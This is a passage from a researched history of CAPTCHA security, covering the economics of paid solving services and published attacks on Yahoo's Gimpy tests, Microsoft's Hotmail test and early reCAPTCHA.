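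Price is a poor definition of "broken" because attackers can pay people to solve any human-solvable scheme from its first day. No technical barrier prevented this, but the market took a few years to form. The earliest advertisement for CAPTCHA typists that Motoyama's group found dates from 2006, with bids of about a cent per answer, although Yahoo's chief scientist suspected in 2002 that abusers were paying people. Solvers might also charge the same price, $1 per 1,000 answers, for a scheme that no program could read and one that a simple script could pass.

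Prices also follow wages more closely than they follow the difficulty of the puzzle. Typists' pay fell by a factor of more than ten between 2007 and 2010, but that drop isn't evidence that programs had improved. Difficulty affects the price mainly by changing how long a worker needs. In December 2009 Microsoft put Asirra, its cats-and-dogs test, on its Club Bing site. Within about five weeks DeCaptcher was selling answers for $4 per 1,000, twice its usual price, and it solved 47 percent of the group's puzzles at a median of 39 seconds each. That price helps a website judge how much protection it is getting, but it can't show when programs became able to tell cats from dogs.

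### What a small price still buys

Motoyama and colleagues accept that CAPTCHAs don't prevent large-scale automated access. But they argue that even a low price for solving them drives out attackers who earn very little per account, and that a website can then save more expensive checks for those who remain. In 2010, Google was already asking for confirmation by text message only after someone had passed a CAPTCHA and then done something suspicious, such as opening several accounts from one address. Motoyama and colleagues report, on evidence they admit is anecdotal, that Gmail accounts had sold for $8 per 1,000 on the underground market and then became hard to find at any price.

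Evidence from Twitter suggests that costlier checks raise the price of fake accounts more than CAPTCHAs do. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers. Accounts without a confirmed email address cost $30 per 1,000 on average, and those with one cost $47, so a CAPTCHA answer at $1 per 1,000 was a small part of the price. Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA only after repeated sign-ups from one IP address, and the sellers avoided it for 65 percent of the accounts by using fresh IP addresses. When they faced one, 92 percent of their attempts failed, but they kept trying until enough got through. Phone checks had a much larger effect on price, with phone-verified Facebook and Gmail accounts costing up to 150 times as much as Twitter accounts without that check.

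It is harder to measure whether the price deters low-value abuse, because people who are put off leave no record. The best data on buyers comes from Nguyen's group, who ran four simulated worker accounts at 2Captcha and a smaller service, 9kw, for 92 days in 2023. Their system altered each incoming task so that the puzzle wouldn't load, which let them record the target site without helping the attacker. They logged 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 sites. About 60 percent were for Twitter, mostly to create bot accounts. Other requests arrived just as tickets for Taylor Swift's concerts in Brazil went on sale, or as visa appointments opened.

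Buyers also requested help with many small jobs, including 7,064 requests to download government data, such as court and tax records, and 581 for automated voting. At the going rate of $1 to $4 per 1,000 puzzles, the government downloads would have cost at most about $28 in total. So the price can deter only abuse that earns a fraction of a cent per puzzle. Nguyen and colleagues call all these requests attacks, but they recorded only the orders and can't tell how many would have succeeded. Their data also came from four worker accounts, which received only part of the traffic.

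### Prices since 2010, and the return of software

After the steep early fall, prices changed little. Dan Woods, of the security company F5, signed up with 2Captcha as both a worker and a customer and noted its rates in April 2021. *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared five services, and *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) listed the prices of seven.

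| Year | Source | Customers pay per 1,000 | Workers earn per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Motoyama and colleagues | $1.00–20.00 | $0.50–1.00 |
| 2012 | Krebs on Security | $0.70–1.00 | $0.35–1.00 |
| 2021 | F5 | $0.75 text, $2.99 reCAPTCHA | $0.30 text, $1.01 reCAPTCHA |
| 2023 | Jin and colleagues | $0.40–1.39 text, $0.60–3.99 other types | $0.26 text, $1.00 images |
| 2026 | Ousat and colleagues | $0.10–5.00 | not reported |

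Woods worked out that 11 hours of non-stop typing would earn $1.20 on text puzzles and $2.02 on reCAPTCHA. (His article puts the workers' share of the customer's price at about 4 percent, but its own figures give 40 percent for text and 34 percent for reCAPTCHA.)

By 2023 software was competing with human solvers again. Four of the services that Jin's group tested advertised human workers, while the fifth, CapSolver, advertised only AI. It was the cheapest for every type of puzzle, at $0.40 per 1,000 for text and $0.60 for hCaptcha, where the others charged $1.79 to $2.99. The group sent each service a puzzle of each type every five minutes for a day, and CapSolver solved over 80 percent of the puzzles of most types. They couldn't look inside the company, but its speed, consistency and prices convinced them that it used software. If they are right, software had become cheaper than people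 for text, reCAPTCHA v2, hCaptcha and the puzzles of the Chinese company GeeTest. Prices can help date that change, though they can't show when attackers were first able to pay for solved CAPTCHAs.

FunCaptcha, a set of puzzles from the company Arkose Labs, was the exception. CapSolver and two of the human services returned "unsolvable" every time. Yet FunCaptcha made up 84 percent of the requests that Nguyen's group recorded in the same year. Twitter's use of FunCaptcha accounted for much of that share, but the group also recorded requests through workers' accounts, and puzzles that software could solve may never have reached those workers.

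CAPTCHA companies cite these prices to criticize each other's products. In *How much is Google’s bot detection really worth?*, hCaptcha argues that Google's detection is weak because attackers pay under $1 per 1,000 to get past reCAPTCHA, a price it says has not risen much since 2016. But hCaptcha sells a rival product, and its own puzzles aren't clearly more expensive to get past. Three of the five services in Jin's comparison charged less for hCaptcha than for reCAPTCHA v2.

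In 2026, Ousat's group ran 100 live trials of each of seven solving services on each type of test it supported. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time. The two fastest took 4 to 11 seconds, whereas people in the study by Searles and colleagues needed 15 to 26 seconds for its image puzzles. Those two services are therefore probably automated. The cheapest service was the slowest on reCAPTCHA v2, at 102 to 132 seconds. General-purpose AI agents can cost much more than people or specialised software. *Robot Visions* (2026) cites one that cost 2.4 cents per puzzle, or $24 per 1,000.

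Only two of the seven services offered to solve hCaptcha, and one of them solved 58 percent on the harder setting. The services did worst on reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle and scores the visitor's browser and behaviour. Three never reached Google's default passing score, the best reached it 63 percent of the time, and the average was 23 percent. Ousat and colleagues think this is because a token produced on someone else's machine carries little of the browsing history that Google scores.

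## Gimpy and EZ-Gimpy, the first distorted-word tests

Manuel Blum's group at Carnegie Mellon designed two distorted-word tests, Gimpy and EZ-Gimpy, after Yahoo asked for help in 2000. Yahoo adopted the easier one, EZ-Gimpy, around September 2001. About a year later, two computer-vision researchers at Berkeley wrote a program that could pass it, but Yahoo kept using it until August 2004.

### Two versions of one test

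A Gimpy puzzle showed about seven distorted, overlapping English words on a cluttered background, and the visitor had to type any three of them. Robinson described a dictionary of 850 words in April 2002, but the version that the Berkeley researchers attacked used a list of 411 and showed ten words, some of them repeated, overlapping in pairs. EZ-Gimpy showed one word from a list of 561 on a background of speckled noise, a grid or some other pattern.

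Yahoo chose EZ-Gimpy because full Gimpy might put off a significant number of the people trying to register. Its chief scientist, Udi Manber, was reluctant to use the full version without more testing.

KDnuggets' *Bot administers automated Turing Test* reported on 21 October 2001 that Yahoo had introduced the test the previous month. Baird and Popat write that Yahoo was using a similar method by the summer of 2000. That would be before Manber took the problem to Carnegie Mellon, so they either meant a different test or got the date wrong.

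The designers wanted a test that would resist automatic attack "for many years", even if attackers had the code. Baird and Popat thought this was realistic. They believed that machines were far worse than people at reading bad images and were catching up slowly, and that hardly any vision system had combined high accuracy, full automation and the ability to handle many kinds of image. Jitendra Malik of Berkeley expected EZ-Gimpy to be fairly easy to break, but told Robinson he didn't know how to solve full Gimpy "yet". By September 2002, he and his student Greg Mori had programs for both.

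### Finding the word in EZ-Gimpy

Before Mori and Malik, Henry Baird and Monica Chew modified text-recognition software until it passed Yahoo's test about 20 percent of the time, according to *Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002). Their program always gave the same answer to the same picture, so Yahoo could have run it on each new puzzle and discarded any it solved. That defence wouldn't have worked against Mori and Malik's program, which already solved over 80 percent of the puzzles. It also samples points at random, so it might solve a puzzle on a second run that it had misread on the first.

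The attack uses a way of describing shapes called shape contexts, which Malik had developed with Serge Belongie. The program finds the edges in an image and picks points along them. Around a given point pᵢ, it divides the image into bins by distance and direction, rather like a dartboard, and counts the other edge points that land in each bin k:

**hᵢ(k) = number of points q ≠ pᵢ for which q − pᵢ lies in bin k**

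The bins get larger further out, so the description locates nearby edges more precisely than distant ones. Bending a letter slightly therefore changes its description only slightly.

Mori and Malik, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, added the direction of the edges. Their program adds up small arrows that show which way the edge runs at each point in a bin, instead of counting the points. This helped a lot against patterned backgrounds. When Mori, Belongie and Malik (2005), in *Efficient Shape Matching Using Shape Contexts*, replaced the arrows with plain counts in their best EZ-Gimpy solver, its success rate fell from 92 percent to 53 percent.

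Mori and Malik built two solvers, one of which finds letters and then assembles them into words. It starts from 26 clean pictures of single letters, with about 2,600 shape contexts computed from them in advance. It samples only 30 to 50 edge points from the puzzle, choosing places where the texture changes, because points inside a patterned background would be wasted. Each sampled point counts as a vote for the letters it resembles and for the positions those letters would have to occupy, with closer matches given more weight.

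Mori and Malik call this stage fast pruning. It typically leaves three to five candidates for every real letter, according to Mori's web page *High Level Description*. In the page's example, an image of the word "profit", the p also resembles an o, and the border between the p and the r looks a bit like a u.

The solver then links the candidates into a graph, connecting one to another if the second lies to the right of the first and the two neither overlap too much nor stand too far apart. Every path through the graph spells a string, but nearly all the strings are nonsense. To avoid checking every path, the solver lists the three-letter combinations in the graph, usually around 1,000 of the 17,576 possible, and discards any dictionary word that contains a combination not on the list. For example, it keeps "profit" only if pro, rof, ofi and fit are all on the list.

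This filter is strict, especially on long words. If the 1,000 combinations were a random sample, a six-letter word that wasn't in the picture would pass about once in 95,000 times. A four-letter word has only two combinations and would pass about once in 300. The solver finally checks that each remaining word lies on a path, which leaves between one and ten words.

Only these words get the slow, detailed comparison. The solver bends each clean letter until it lines up with the letter in the puzzle, then scores the fit by how much bending it took and how much difference remains. A word's score is the average over its letters, and the solver picks the word with the lowest score. In the example, "profit" scored 9.42 and "roll", the only other word left, scored 11.94.

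Mori and Malik generated 200 puzzles with the Carnegie Mellon group's published code. They used nine to tune the solver and tested it on the other 191. It solved 158 of those, or 83 percent.

### Why Gimpy needed whole words

The letter-based solver would have failed on full Gimpy at its first step, because a letter-sized patch where two words overlap is nearly unreadable even for a person who can read the whole word. Mori and Malik's other solver therefore matches entire words, using wide, flat shape contexts that reach about four letters to either side.

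Comparing these with every word in the dictionary would have taken too long, so the solver first looks for the opening or closing pair of letters, which is often the most legible part of a word. The 411 words have only 128 different opening pairs and 112 different closing pairs, so identifying one pair narrows the choice a lot. The solver keeps about 20 words, then cuts them to about four with a quick whole-word comparison.

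The solver then guesses one word of an overlapping pair, erases the edges that belong to it, and searches what remains for the other word. It tries four guesses for the first word and, for each of those, four for the second, which gives 16 combinations. For each combination, it draws the two words overlaid and compares the drawing with the puzzle. It counts only the best-matching 30 percent of each word's edge points, because the overlap has usually ruined the middle of the word. It answers with the three best-scoring words.

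This solver passed 33 percent of the puzzles, but it was tested on only 24, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 55 percent. It got at least one word right in 92 percent of the puzzles and at least two in 75 percent. Mori and Malik weren't surprised by the drop, because a solver that reads single words with 70 percent accuracy should get three right only about 34 percent of the time. Even 16 percent is well above most thresholds that researchers have proposed.

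Whole-word matching also did better on EZ-Gimpy, where the letters are readable. It solved 176 of the same 191 puzzles, or 92 percent. Mori and colleagues later traced the 15 failures. In nine, the right word never reached the shortlist, and in six, the detailed comparison selected the wrong word from it. Matching whole words probably worked better because a word has far more edges to match than a letter does, so clutter over one part does less harm.

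### Later solvers and a test without words

Other groups soon matched or beat these results. In *Shape Context and Chamfer Matching in Cluttered Scenes*, Thayananthan, Stenger and colleagues (2003) compared shape contexts with chamfer matching, which lays an outline over an image and measures how far the outline's points are from the nearest edges. They found that clutter strongly affected shape contexts. On EZ-Gimpy, they tried distorted versions of every word on the list and succeeded about 93 percent of the time, too close to Mori and Malik's 92 percent to count as an advance.

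Moy, Jones and colleagues at Areté Associates, a California company, raised the figure to 99 percent in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs* (2004), with ten errors in 1,000 new puzzles. Their program removes most of the background, then compares the puzzle with a clean picture of each of the 561 words. In each clean picture it has already marked the three small discs that least resemble the rest of the word. It finds the best match for these discs in the puzzle and works outwards from them, fitting 24 overlapping patches that it can rotate, stretch or shrink. A puzzle took about 18 seconds on a dual-processor computer, so one such machine could have solved more than 4,700 a day.

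The same group also attacked Gimpy-r, a Carnegie Mellon test that showed four random letters instead of a word. The letters came from a set of 19, so there were 19⁴ = 130,321 possible answers, too many to compare one by one. The program cut the picture along lines midway between neighbouring letters and stretched each piece to undo the distortion. It sorted the letters by whether they contained a closed loop, as "o" and "q" do, since bending a letter can't create or remove a loop. Then it picked the clean letter whose outline needed the least distortion to fit.

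That alone solved 52 percent of the puzzles. Moy and colleagues then tabulated which letters the program confused and wrote rules to separate them, such as measuring the height of the arch to tell "h" from "n". The rules raised the success rate to 85 percent on the group's own 564 puzzles. On 736 new puzzles from Luis von Ahn, one of the test's designers, the program solved 576, or 78 percent, a drop the group blamed on excessive tuning. The lower rate is the one to use, and it corresponds to about 94 percent accuracy per letter.

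### The short word list

EZ-Gimpy's word list was so short that blind guessing would have exceeded Chellapilla and Simard's limit of 0.01 percent. Anyone who typed the same word from the list every time would have passed once in 561 tries, or 0.18 percent of the time.

| Scheme | Answer required | Chance that a blind guess passes | Best success rate by 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy | one word from 561 | 1 in 561 | 99% |
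| Gimpy | three of the words shown, from 411 | at most about 1 in 96,000 | 33% |
| Gimpy-r | four letters from 19 | 1 in 130,321 | 78% |

The figure for Gimpy assumes ten different words in the picture, and repeats would make guessing harder still. So Yahoo took on this flaw when it chose the version easier for its customers. At 5,000 attempts a minute, a rate in line with the abuse before the test, blind guessing would still have opened about nine accounts a minute, unless Yahoo limited attempts otherwise. The test would have greatly reduced abuse without stopping it. Under the looser 1 percent standard of 2011, guessing wouldn't have counted as a break.

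The list also helped the real solvers. Mori and Malik's letter-based program used it to throw out nonsense strings, and whole-word matching is practical only when there are few words to match. It is hard to say how much the list contributed, because nobody ran the same solver with and without it. But EZ-Gimpy would have been broken anyway, since Chellapilla and Simard ignored the list and still solved about a third of the puzzles. Similarly, Gimpy-r had no word list, and Moy's group still broke it.

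Mori and Malik's attack bears on the claim that breaking a CAPTCHA advances AI. Blum said he was delighted by it, particularly because they had used a very general technique. In *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (2004), von Ahn, Blum and Langford called it "significant progress in the general area of text recognition". That seems a little generous, because although the shape matching was general, the finished solver could read only the words on a short list it had in advance.

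### Two more years in service

The newsletter *SIAM News* reported the attack on 7 November 2002, and the *New York Times* reported it on 10 December. Mori and Malik presented the full paper in June 2003. They wrote that Yahoo could no longer use the test to screen out bots. Manber told Robinson that the result was nice from an academic point of view, "but with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done."

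In February 2004, von Ahn and colleagues still listed Yahoo as a user of their design. They wrote that CAPTCHAs work because no program can read distorted text as well as people can, but in the same article they welcomed a program that passed Yahoo's test over 80 percent of the time. Chellapilla and Simard date Yahoo's replacement of EZ-Gimpy to August 2004, though they also give the date as "after Sept'04". EZ-Gimpy was therefore in service for about a year before Mori and Malik's attack and almost two years after it.

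The new test used random strings of letters and digits instead of dictionary words, in black and white, with lines and arcs as clutter. Programs could no longer guess words from a dictionary, but Chellapilla and Simard's solver read a larger share of the new puzzles than of the old ones.

It is unclear whether spammers ever used a program like Mori and Malik's against Yahoo. Manber's remark that account abuse kept rising dates from April 2002, five months before the attack, so the attack can't have caused that rise. A spammer might have been able to copy Baird and Chew's weaker program by then, but Manber already suspected that people were doing at least some of the work. The only later hint is a January 2004 note, *Solving and creating captchas with free porn* (Willison, 2004), which links to an account of spammers who offered people pornography in return for answers but names no website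 that they targeted.

If people were doing most of the solving, a test harder for programs would not have helped Yahoo much. Manber told Robinson that the real problem was "how to tell that somebody is the same person", and that Yahoo was trying other ways to detect when many answers came from one source. This may be why Yahoo did not rush to replace EZ-Gimpy.

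## Microsoft's test built to keep letters from being separated, 2002 to 2008

Hotmail, Microsoft's free email service, used its own distorted-text test from 2002. Microsoft's researchers thought programs were good at recognising letters but bad at finding them, so they designed the test to make letters hard to find. In the summer of 2007, a lecturer and a doctoral student at Newcastle University wrote a program that used very simple image processing to separate the test's letters more than 90 percent of the time.

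### Six schemes and one small network

The best evidence for Microsoft's approach came from attacks on other companies' tests. In 2004 Chellapilla and Simard, who worked at Microsoft Research, attacked six schemes and labelled 2,500 puzzles from each by hand. For each scheme, they used 2,000 puzzles to train and test a small neural network that recognised single characters, and the other 500 to measure how often their program located the characters. They kept the network's design the same for all six schemes but trained it from scratch for each.

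Each scheme needed its own routine for finding the characters, though the routine was usually short. In general, the program turned the picture black and white and kept the connected blobs of ink about the size of a character. Where lines crossed the text, it first shrank all the dark shapes until the thin lines vanished, then grew back whatever was left.

| Scheme | Characters | Segmentation | Recognition per character | Success rate |
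|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 7 | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 5 | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo version 2 | 5 (average) | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo EZ-Gimpy | 4.8 (average) | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 6.23 (average) | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google (Gmail) | 6.5 (average) | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.89% |

Yahoo version 2 is the test that replaced EZ-Gimpy. Its success rate is 0.584 × 0.952⁵, or 45.7 percent.

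Chellapilla and Simard concluded that most of the errors came from segmentation. Their figures support this for four of the schemes, but not for Mailblocks or Register.com. On Mailblocks, the program failed 11 percent of puzzles because it couldn't find the letters and another 23 percent because it misread them. On Register.com, the figures were 5 percent and 48 percent. Comparing the schemes supports their conclusion better. Google's letters were slightly easier to recognise than Register.com's, yet the program passed Register.com's test almost ten times as often because it could seldom separate Google's letters.

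The paper shows Microsoft's own test alongside the other six but reports no attack on it.

### People against networks on single letters

In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005), Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues tested whether distorting each letter more would stop a network. They gave the same kinds of distorted character to a network and to 44 employees of a large software company. Each picture held one capital letter or digit, so there was nothing to separate. In seven experiments, they raised one kind of distortion at a time from mild to nearly unreadable. Two experiments bent the character, either in small ripples or in larger curves. The other five added thick or thin arcs that crossed it, lay beside it or cut gaps in it. For each experiment, they generated 110,000 characters, trained the network on 90,000 and tested it on 10,000.

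The network matched or beat the people in all seven. At the second-highest level of rippling, it was right more than 99.5 percent of the time, while people did poorly. It made many errors only when thick arcs were drawn across the character. At the highest density of arcs, it misread 34 percent of characters, but people did worse.

The comparison slightly favoured the network, which had trained on 90,000 examples in the same typeface, while the people had no practice. The network's lead was also largest at levels of distortion that no website could use. At mild levels, both were right nearly every time. A designer needs a distortion that people can read and programs can't, and none of the seven provided one. Chellapilla's group concluded that recognition could no longer contribute much to a test's security and that future designs would have to make the letters hard to separate.

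### Arcs as false letters

*Using Character Recognition and Segmentation to Tell Computer from Humans*, a 2003 paper on Microsoft's Hotmail test, already assumed that segmentation was much harder for programs than recognition. It reported that the test had significantly reduced daily registrations with little effect on customer support. Microsoft added more arcs in spring 2004 and kept adjusting the design after that.

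By 2007 each puzzle showed eight characters, a mix of capital letters and digits, in dark blue on light grey. Thick arcs lay near the characters without touching them. These arcs were about as wide as the heavy strokes of a letter, so that a program would mistake them for characters. Thin arcs ran through the characters and joined them together, and other thin arcs, in the background colour, cut cracks in the characters.

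Chellapilla and colleagues tested two designs of this kind on 38 people, one of them similar to the version on Hotmail. People read just over 91 percent of the characters correctly on the Hotmail-like design and just over 89 percent on the other, which the group considered surprisingly good. But if errors are independent, someone who reads 91 percent of characters correctly would pass only 47 percent of eight-character puzzles, far below the group's target of about 90 percent. The true pass rate was probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in the hardest puzzles, but the study doesn't establish that the design met the target.

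The evidence on security was weaker. When the group ran a trained network over a whole picture, the network marked between one and four false characters for every real one. Someone who picked eight characters at random from 16 candidates would be right once in 12,870 tries, and from 32 candidates, once in 10.5 million. Both rates are below the group's limit of 1 in 10,000, but an attacker has no reason to pick at random. The group acknowledged that a program could improve its odds by assuming that the characters ran from left to right and hardly overlapped. It described how to build such a program but had no results from one.

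### Separating the letters

In *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008), Yan and El Ahmad describe collecting 100 puzzles from Microsoft's website, studying them for regularities, and writing a program to exploit what they found.

The program turns the picture black and white and repairs thin breaks in the characters. It cuts the picture wherever a column contains no ink. Then it fills each connected shape with its own colour, like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program. This separates shapes that a vertical cut would miss. Each shape is now a character, an arc, or several of these joined together.

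Next it has to discard the arcs, which turned out to be easy. Arcs usually contained less ink than characters and tended to lie near the top or bottom of the picture, while the characters sat side by side along the middle. Unlike many characters, such as A, B and 8, the thick arcs never enclosed a hole.

Some characters are still joined at this point. Every puzzle had exactly eight characters, so the program can use the number of shapes and their widths to work out which ones hold two or three. It slices those into equal parts.

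Yan and El Ahmad's program separated all eight characters in 91 of the 100 puzzles they had studied and in 92 percent of 500 new ones, although they note that the new set happened to favour the program slightly. It took about 84 milliseconds per puzzle on a desktop computer with a 1.86 GHz Intel Core 2 processor and 2 GB of memory. At that speed, the computer could process about 43,000 puzzles an hour.

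The overall success rate of 61 percent is an estimate, because Yan and El Ahmad didn't build a character recogniser. They took a recognition rate of 95 percent from Microsoft's own research and calculated 0.92 × 0.95⁸. They thought this was cautious, since the characters on Hotmail were less distorted than those in Microsoft's experiments. Even with a recogniser that was right only half the time, the program would have solved 0.36 percent of puzzles, 36 times Microsoft's limit of 0.01 percent.

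### A design error

The thick arcs failed because they didn't touch the letters, so a program could find them as separate shapes and remove them. Arcs drawn across the letters would have been much harder for neural networks to handle, but Microsoft avoided this because people couldn't have read the result. The fixed length of eight characters was a more obvious mistake, since varying it would not have inconvenienced visitors.

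The attack required no advance in machine vision. It used elementary operations, such as filling connected shapes and counting the ink in each column, and assumed a recogniser that already existed. The break is therefore evidence against the win-win argument, which holds that whoever breaks a CAPTCHA has solved a useful AI problem. Yan and El Ahmad thought that Microsoft, Yahoo and Google had all designed their tests without thinking enough like security engineers, who habitually ask what could go wrong. That seems fair in Microsoft's case, since its researchers had measured how well their test resisted known attacks and random guessing, but not what someone could do after studying 100 examples.

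Yan and El Ahmad didn't think they had refuted the principle. They recommended crowding the letters together so that they touch, as Google did. Their program separated the letters in only 12 of 100 Google puzzles, for an estimated success rate of 8.7 percent. It succeeded on those 12 only because Google had left gaps between the letters.

Yahoo's two tests from that period allow a rough comparison. Until March 2008, Yahoo relied on lines and arcs across the letters, and Yan and El Ahmad estimated that they could solve about 60 percent of those puzzles. They estimated 25.9 percent for its next test, which crowded the letters together. Even that test had obvious flaws. For example, a program could often tell how many letters there were from the width of the text.

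Crowding also makes the text harder for people to read, because "cl" starts to look like "d" and "rn" like "m". Yan and El Ahmad found such ambiguities in 6 percent of Google's puzzles and about 10 percent of Yahoo's new ones. Still, crowded letters were the best defence available until researchers built generic solvers that could read them.

### Microsoft's response

Yan and El Ahmad told Microsoft about the attack in September 2007. According to their web page about the work, they kept the paper confidential until 10 April 2008 at Microsoft's request. Microsoft thanked them and offered to list them on a new site crediting people who report security flaws responsibly. Yan and El Ahmad never released their attack program.

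Spammers were getting through before the paper came out. The programming blog Coding Horror, which had called the Yahoo, Hotmail and Google tests "unbreakable" in November 2007, later listed reports that all three had been broken. On 17 January 2008 InformationWeek reported that Yahoo's test had been broken, and the security company Websense reported the same of Hotmail's on 6 February and Google's on 22 February. The breaks may have started earlier. Another security company, MessageLabs, dated the first ones at Yahoo and Hotmail to July 2007, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers Crack Gmail's CAPTCHA*.

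### Software or paid people?

On Hotmail, a program on an infected computer filled in the sign-up form, sent the picture to a remote server and typed in the text that came back. Websense, which could observe the infected computer but not the server, saw the program succeed about one time in three. iTnews' *Microsoft's Windows Live Mail security cracked* reported that Websense didn't know how the spammers were reading the text. In principle, the server could have been sending the pictures to people to type out.

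More evidence is available about Gmail, where the success rate was about 20 percent. The spammers' program sent each picture to two servers. jmason.ie's *Google's CAPTCHA* (2008) argued from Websense's records that people handled the pictures sent to the first server and software handled those sent to the second. A page on the first server told readers in Russian not to enter random characters and said that an administrator would check their answers before paying them. The program also waited 40 seconds between contacting the first server and the second, long enough for a person to type an answer. Websense had described the second server's results as very poor. The blog suggested that the spammers were using the typists' answers to train and test their software.

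Google agreed that people were involved. Its engineer Brad Taylor said the sign-ups were "clearly done by humans", because they rose and fell with the times when people in particular places finished work, according to The Register's *Russian serfs paid $3 a day to break CAPTCHAs* (2008). Taylor had access to data that outsiders lacked, but Google also had an interest in saying that its puzzles still worked. (The $3 in the headline seems to be a misreading. In the translation on jmason.ie, it is the smallest sum the service would pay out, not a day's wage.)

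The low success rates are a reason to doubt that people did all the work. The human solving services that Motoyama's group tested in 2010 typically got 80 to 90 percent of answers right, so typists should have got far more than one in five right. In *Evading CAPTCHA*, Overton (2008) suspected a mixture of programs and people on all three services. He also described a program from late 2007 that tricked people into solving Yahoo's puzzles without pay by showing them a model who removed a piece of clothing after each correct answer.

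In *Scientists help Microsoft and Yahoo improve online security* (2008), a Newcastle University statement, Yan countered suggestions that cheap labour explained the rise in spam. He pointed out that computers could break these tests much more easily than people had thought. That is true, but it doesn't show what the spammers were using, and he and El Ahmad wrote in their own paper that this was unclear. Software probably solved some of the tests on Hotmail, where a simple attack was possible. On Gmail, people probably supplied most of the correct answers, so the 20 percent figure shouldn't be taken as a program's success rate.

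The effect on spam was modest at first. MessageLabs found that webmail accounts sent 4.6 percent of all spam in February 2008, and Yahoo accounts sent 88.7 percent of that. Gmail's share doubled in a month, but only from 1.3 to 2.6 percent. For the figures to add up, these must also be shares of webmail spam, which means Gmail accounts sent about one in 800 of all spam messages.

Microsoft revised the Hotmail test later in 2008. By 30 September, Websense had reported that spammers had got past the new version too, according to a forum post by Baxter (2008). They succeeded once in every eight to ten attempts, and an answer took about 6 seconds on average, according to Microsoft's *Websense reports on breaking Hotmail's CAPTCHA*. The fastest human service in Motoyama's study had a median time of 9.4 seconds, so the spammers' speed suggests they used software, as does their high failure rate.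 The revision had cut their success rate by about two-thirds, but they still succeeded roughly a thousand times as often as Microsoft's researchers had said a program should.

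## reCAPTCHA's distorted text, 2007 to 2018

A program generated Hotmail's puzzles, so an attacker could work out the program's rules by studying a hundred of them. In 2007 Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon launched reCAPTCHA, which took its words from scanned books and newspapers instead. Google later bought it and kept the text puzzles running until 2018.

### Words that software had failed to read

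Archives were scanning old print in bulk, but text-recognition software misread about a fifth of the words on faded pages. *reCAPTCHA*, a 2008 paper in *Science* by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, describes a service that had website visitors transcribe such words. Two recognition programs read each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or the word wasn't in an English dictionary, the service distorted it further and showed it to a visitor beside a control word whose correct reading was already known. The visitor had to type both words, but passed or failed only on the control word. Their answer for the other word counted as a vote on its correct reading.

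Each person's reading counted as one vote and each of the two programs' readings as half a vote, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to be accepted. A word became a control word for later visitors only if the first three people gave the same reading and it differed from both programs' readings.

In reCAPTCHA's first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion of its puzzles and deciphered over 440 million words, enough for about 17,600 books. In a test on 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, reCAPTCHA got 99.1 percent of the words right, compared with 83.5 percent for ordinary text-recognition software. It made 216 errors, while professional transcribers made 189. Visitors passed 96.1 percent of the time and took about 13 seconds, no longer than for a conventional puzzle of seven random letters.

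### Why it was supposed to be hard by construction

Control words made up about 4 percent of the words in the scanned books. Von Ahn's group argued that a program able to read a share p of the puzzles would therefore raise the accuracy of the best recognition software by

**0.04 × p**

This is the win-win argument again, with a much better reduction than EZ-Gimpy's, because people already wanted to solve the hard problem. But the gain is small at the success rates that matter to an attacker. At 5 percent, the rate at which reCAPTCHA's developers considered a test broken, text recognition would improve by 0.2 percentage points, so someone could break reCAPTCHA long before helping libraries much.

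The group also argued that reCAPTCHA's distortions were harder for a program to learn. Artificial distortions come from a limited set of transformations, which a program can learn from examples. reCAPTCHA's words had also faded with age and picked up noise in the scanner, and nobody had a good model of how print decays. The group tried three earlier attacks, including Mori and Malik's, and all three failed on every puzzle. This was a fairly easy test to pass, since their designers had tuned them to other schemes.

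reCAPTCHA also departed from the rule, which von Ahn and Blum had helped to write in 2003, that a CAPTCHA's code should be public. Baecher, Büscher and colleagues, in *Breaking reCAPTCHA*, thought that secrecy helped to explain why it lasted. Attackers had to infer how the puzzles varied, and the operator could change them on every website at once.

### Attacks and repairs, 2009 to 2011

The first puzzles had a horizontal line through each word. In December 2009 Jonathan Wilkins published an attack that shaved pixels off the edges of dark shapes and added them back until the line disappeared, ran ordinary recognition software on the result, and corrected the output with a dictionary. On 200 puzzles from early 2008, the program read both words correctly in 5 percent and exactly one word in another 25 percent. reCAPTCHA checked only the control word, so if half of those single words were control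 words, the program would have passed 17.5 percent of the puzzles.

The operator had already dropped the line by then. This may have been a mistake, because plain recognition software, which had solved none of the first version's puzzles, now solved about 5 percent with no preparation. But Wilkins tried only 40 of the newer puzzles, so 5 percent means two correct answers. Even the result on 200 puzzles was uncertain; in their 2010 survey, Baecher and colleagues calculated an 80 percent confidence interval of 3 to 7 percent. That estimate was probably too low, though, since Wilkins's program did much better when Motoyama's group tested it.

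Soon after Wilkins published, reCAPTCHA began laying an ellipse over the words and inverting the colours inside it. The survey predicted that this wouldn't stop attacks for long. The ellipse had smooth edges and formed a large dark blob, so a program could find it easily, and once the program removed it, the old attacks should work again.

Houck's 2010 attack, which Google played down, worked much as the survey had predicted. The program removed the ellipse, split words into letters at the dips in their upper outline and passed the letters to recognition software. Houck estimated a success rate of about 10 percent from roughly 5,000 puzzles, assuming that when the program read only one word correctly, that word was the control word about three times in four. The operator then removed the ellipse and made the distortion more regular, and Houck's estimate for the adapted program rose to 30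 percent.

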